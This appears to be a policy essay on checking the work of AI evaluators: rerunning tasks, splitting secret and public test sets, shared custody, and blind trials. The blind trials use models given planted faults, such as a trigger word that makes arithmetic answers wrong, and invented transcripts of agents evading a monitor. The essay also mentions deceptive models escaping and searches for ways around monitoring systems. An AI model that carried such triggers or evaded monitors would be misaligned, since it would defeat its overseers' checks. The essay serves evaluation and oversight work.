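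After reporting a disagreement over a measured score, the evaluators could try to settle it by exchanging their logs and settings and rerunning a sample of tasks with each other's software. If B's score rose from 50% to 60% when it used A's software, the difference in software would account for 10 of the 12 points between the two scores. A third evaluator could then examine that software instead of repeating the whole evaluation.

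Judgements are harder to settle because there may be nothing to rerun. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model is speeding up dangerous research could at least show each other their evidence, but developers would have to permit this in their confidentiality agreements. Otherwise, each evaluator might be forbidden to share something that would change the other's mind. If the disagreement concerned a serious risk and remained unresolved, the evaluators could take it to the developer's board or another oversight body, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for serious or unresolved concerns.

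### Secret test sets

Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops rival evaluators from repeating the test. The developer may see the questions anyway, because an evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send them there.

A partial solution is to publish some of the tasks and keep the rest secret. Suppose an evaluator writes 400 similar tasks and publishes half of them. If a model later solves 80% of the public tasks and 60% of the secret ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has probably trained the model on the public half, perhaps by accident. Rivals could use the public tasks to check the evaluator's software and marking, but they would still have to trust the evaluator about the secret tasks.

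Shared custody would go further by having a body independent of the rival evaluators hold the secret tasks, run any approved evaluator's software on them, and return the scores without revealing the questions. This would show whether two evaluators' software gave the same result, but the evaluators couldn't spot a task with a misnamed file, because they couldn't read the tasks. The custodian would therefore have to let a few people from rival organisations inspect the tasks under strict secrecy.

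Evaluators also can't use all their secret tasks for the final score. An evaluator often has to adjust its instructions and settings to get the best out of a model, and it should do this on separate tasks. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final score. A suite of 100 tasks might then leave only 25 for scoring. If the model solved about 60% of those, the uncertainty would be roughly 20 points either way. Evaluators that pooled their secret tasks could report much more precise scores, which gives rivals a practical reason to accept shared custody.

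### Blind trials of evaluators

A water laboratory can make errors that its competitors can't detect, so the organiser of a proficiency test checks its measurements on a sample whose lead content is known. Models with deliberately planted faults could be used in the same way in AI, both as an entry test for evaluators and to check whether two licensed evaluators are equally good.

Twenty faulty models might be enough to license an evaluator, but comparing evaluators would take more. If one evaluator finds 17 of 20 planted faults and another finds 14, the gap of 15 percentage points could easily be luck. The government would need about 60 faults to be reasonably sure that a gap of that size was real.

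Training 60 faulty models from scratch would be far too expensive. Adding faults to copies of an existing model would cost much less, but evaluators would still need time to examine each one. If half the models they received were faulty, and they spent as long on those as on real ones, the trials would double their workload.

A realistic trial could also be dangerous, because a model trained to deceive its overseers might escape or somebody might release it. It would be safer for the government to give the model a harmless habit, such as deliberately giving wrong answers to arithmetic questions that contain a certain word. Finding that habit would demonstrate some of the skills needed to find a dangerous one, but making the habit more like a dangerous one would also make the model more dangerous.

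Embedded evaluators are particularly hard to test blind because they know which models the company is developing. The government or the developer could instead plant fake evidence in the records that evaluators review. For example, it could add 20 invented transcripts of agents evading a monitor to 1,300 real ones and count how many each team found. This wouldn't require building a dangerous model, and two teams could search the same records. The organiser would have to reveal the invented transcripts before the teams published anything, or a fictional incident might end up in a public report.

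### When evaluators should differ

All these methods help when two evaluators should get the same answer, such as when they measure a score, check whether a company followed a rule or verify a numerical claim. In an open-ended search for flaws, different findings can be more useful. If METR and Apollo Research each found five ways around the same monitoring system, with no overlap, the developer could fix ten flaws. If they found the same five, the second search would increase confidence in the first but add no new flaws.

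Unlike measurements, which need a common method, searches for flaws also need a variety of methods. One team might read transcripts while another examines the model's internal workings. If both had to follow the same detailed procedure, their reports would be easier to compare, but they would probably miss the same flaws. An evaluator hired to search for flaws should therefore have to report what it searched and for how long, but not have to use its predecessor's methods.

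The overlap between two searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose evaluator A finds 12 flaws and B, working independently, finds 10, of which 6 are also on A's list. B found half of the flaws A found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 20. Together they found 16 different flaws, so about 4 would remain undiscovered.

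The estimate will probably be too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both evaluators tend to find the easy ones. It also fails if A tells B where to look, so the developer should keep the two searches separate until both are finished and then let the evaluators compare their lists.
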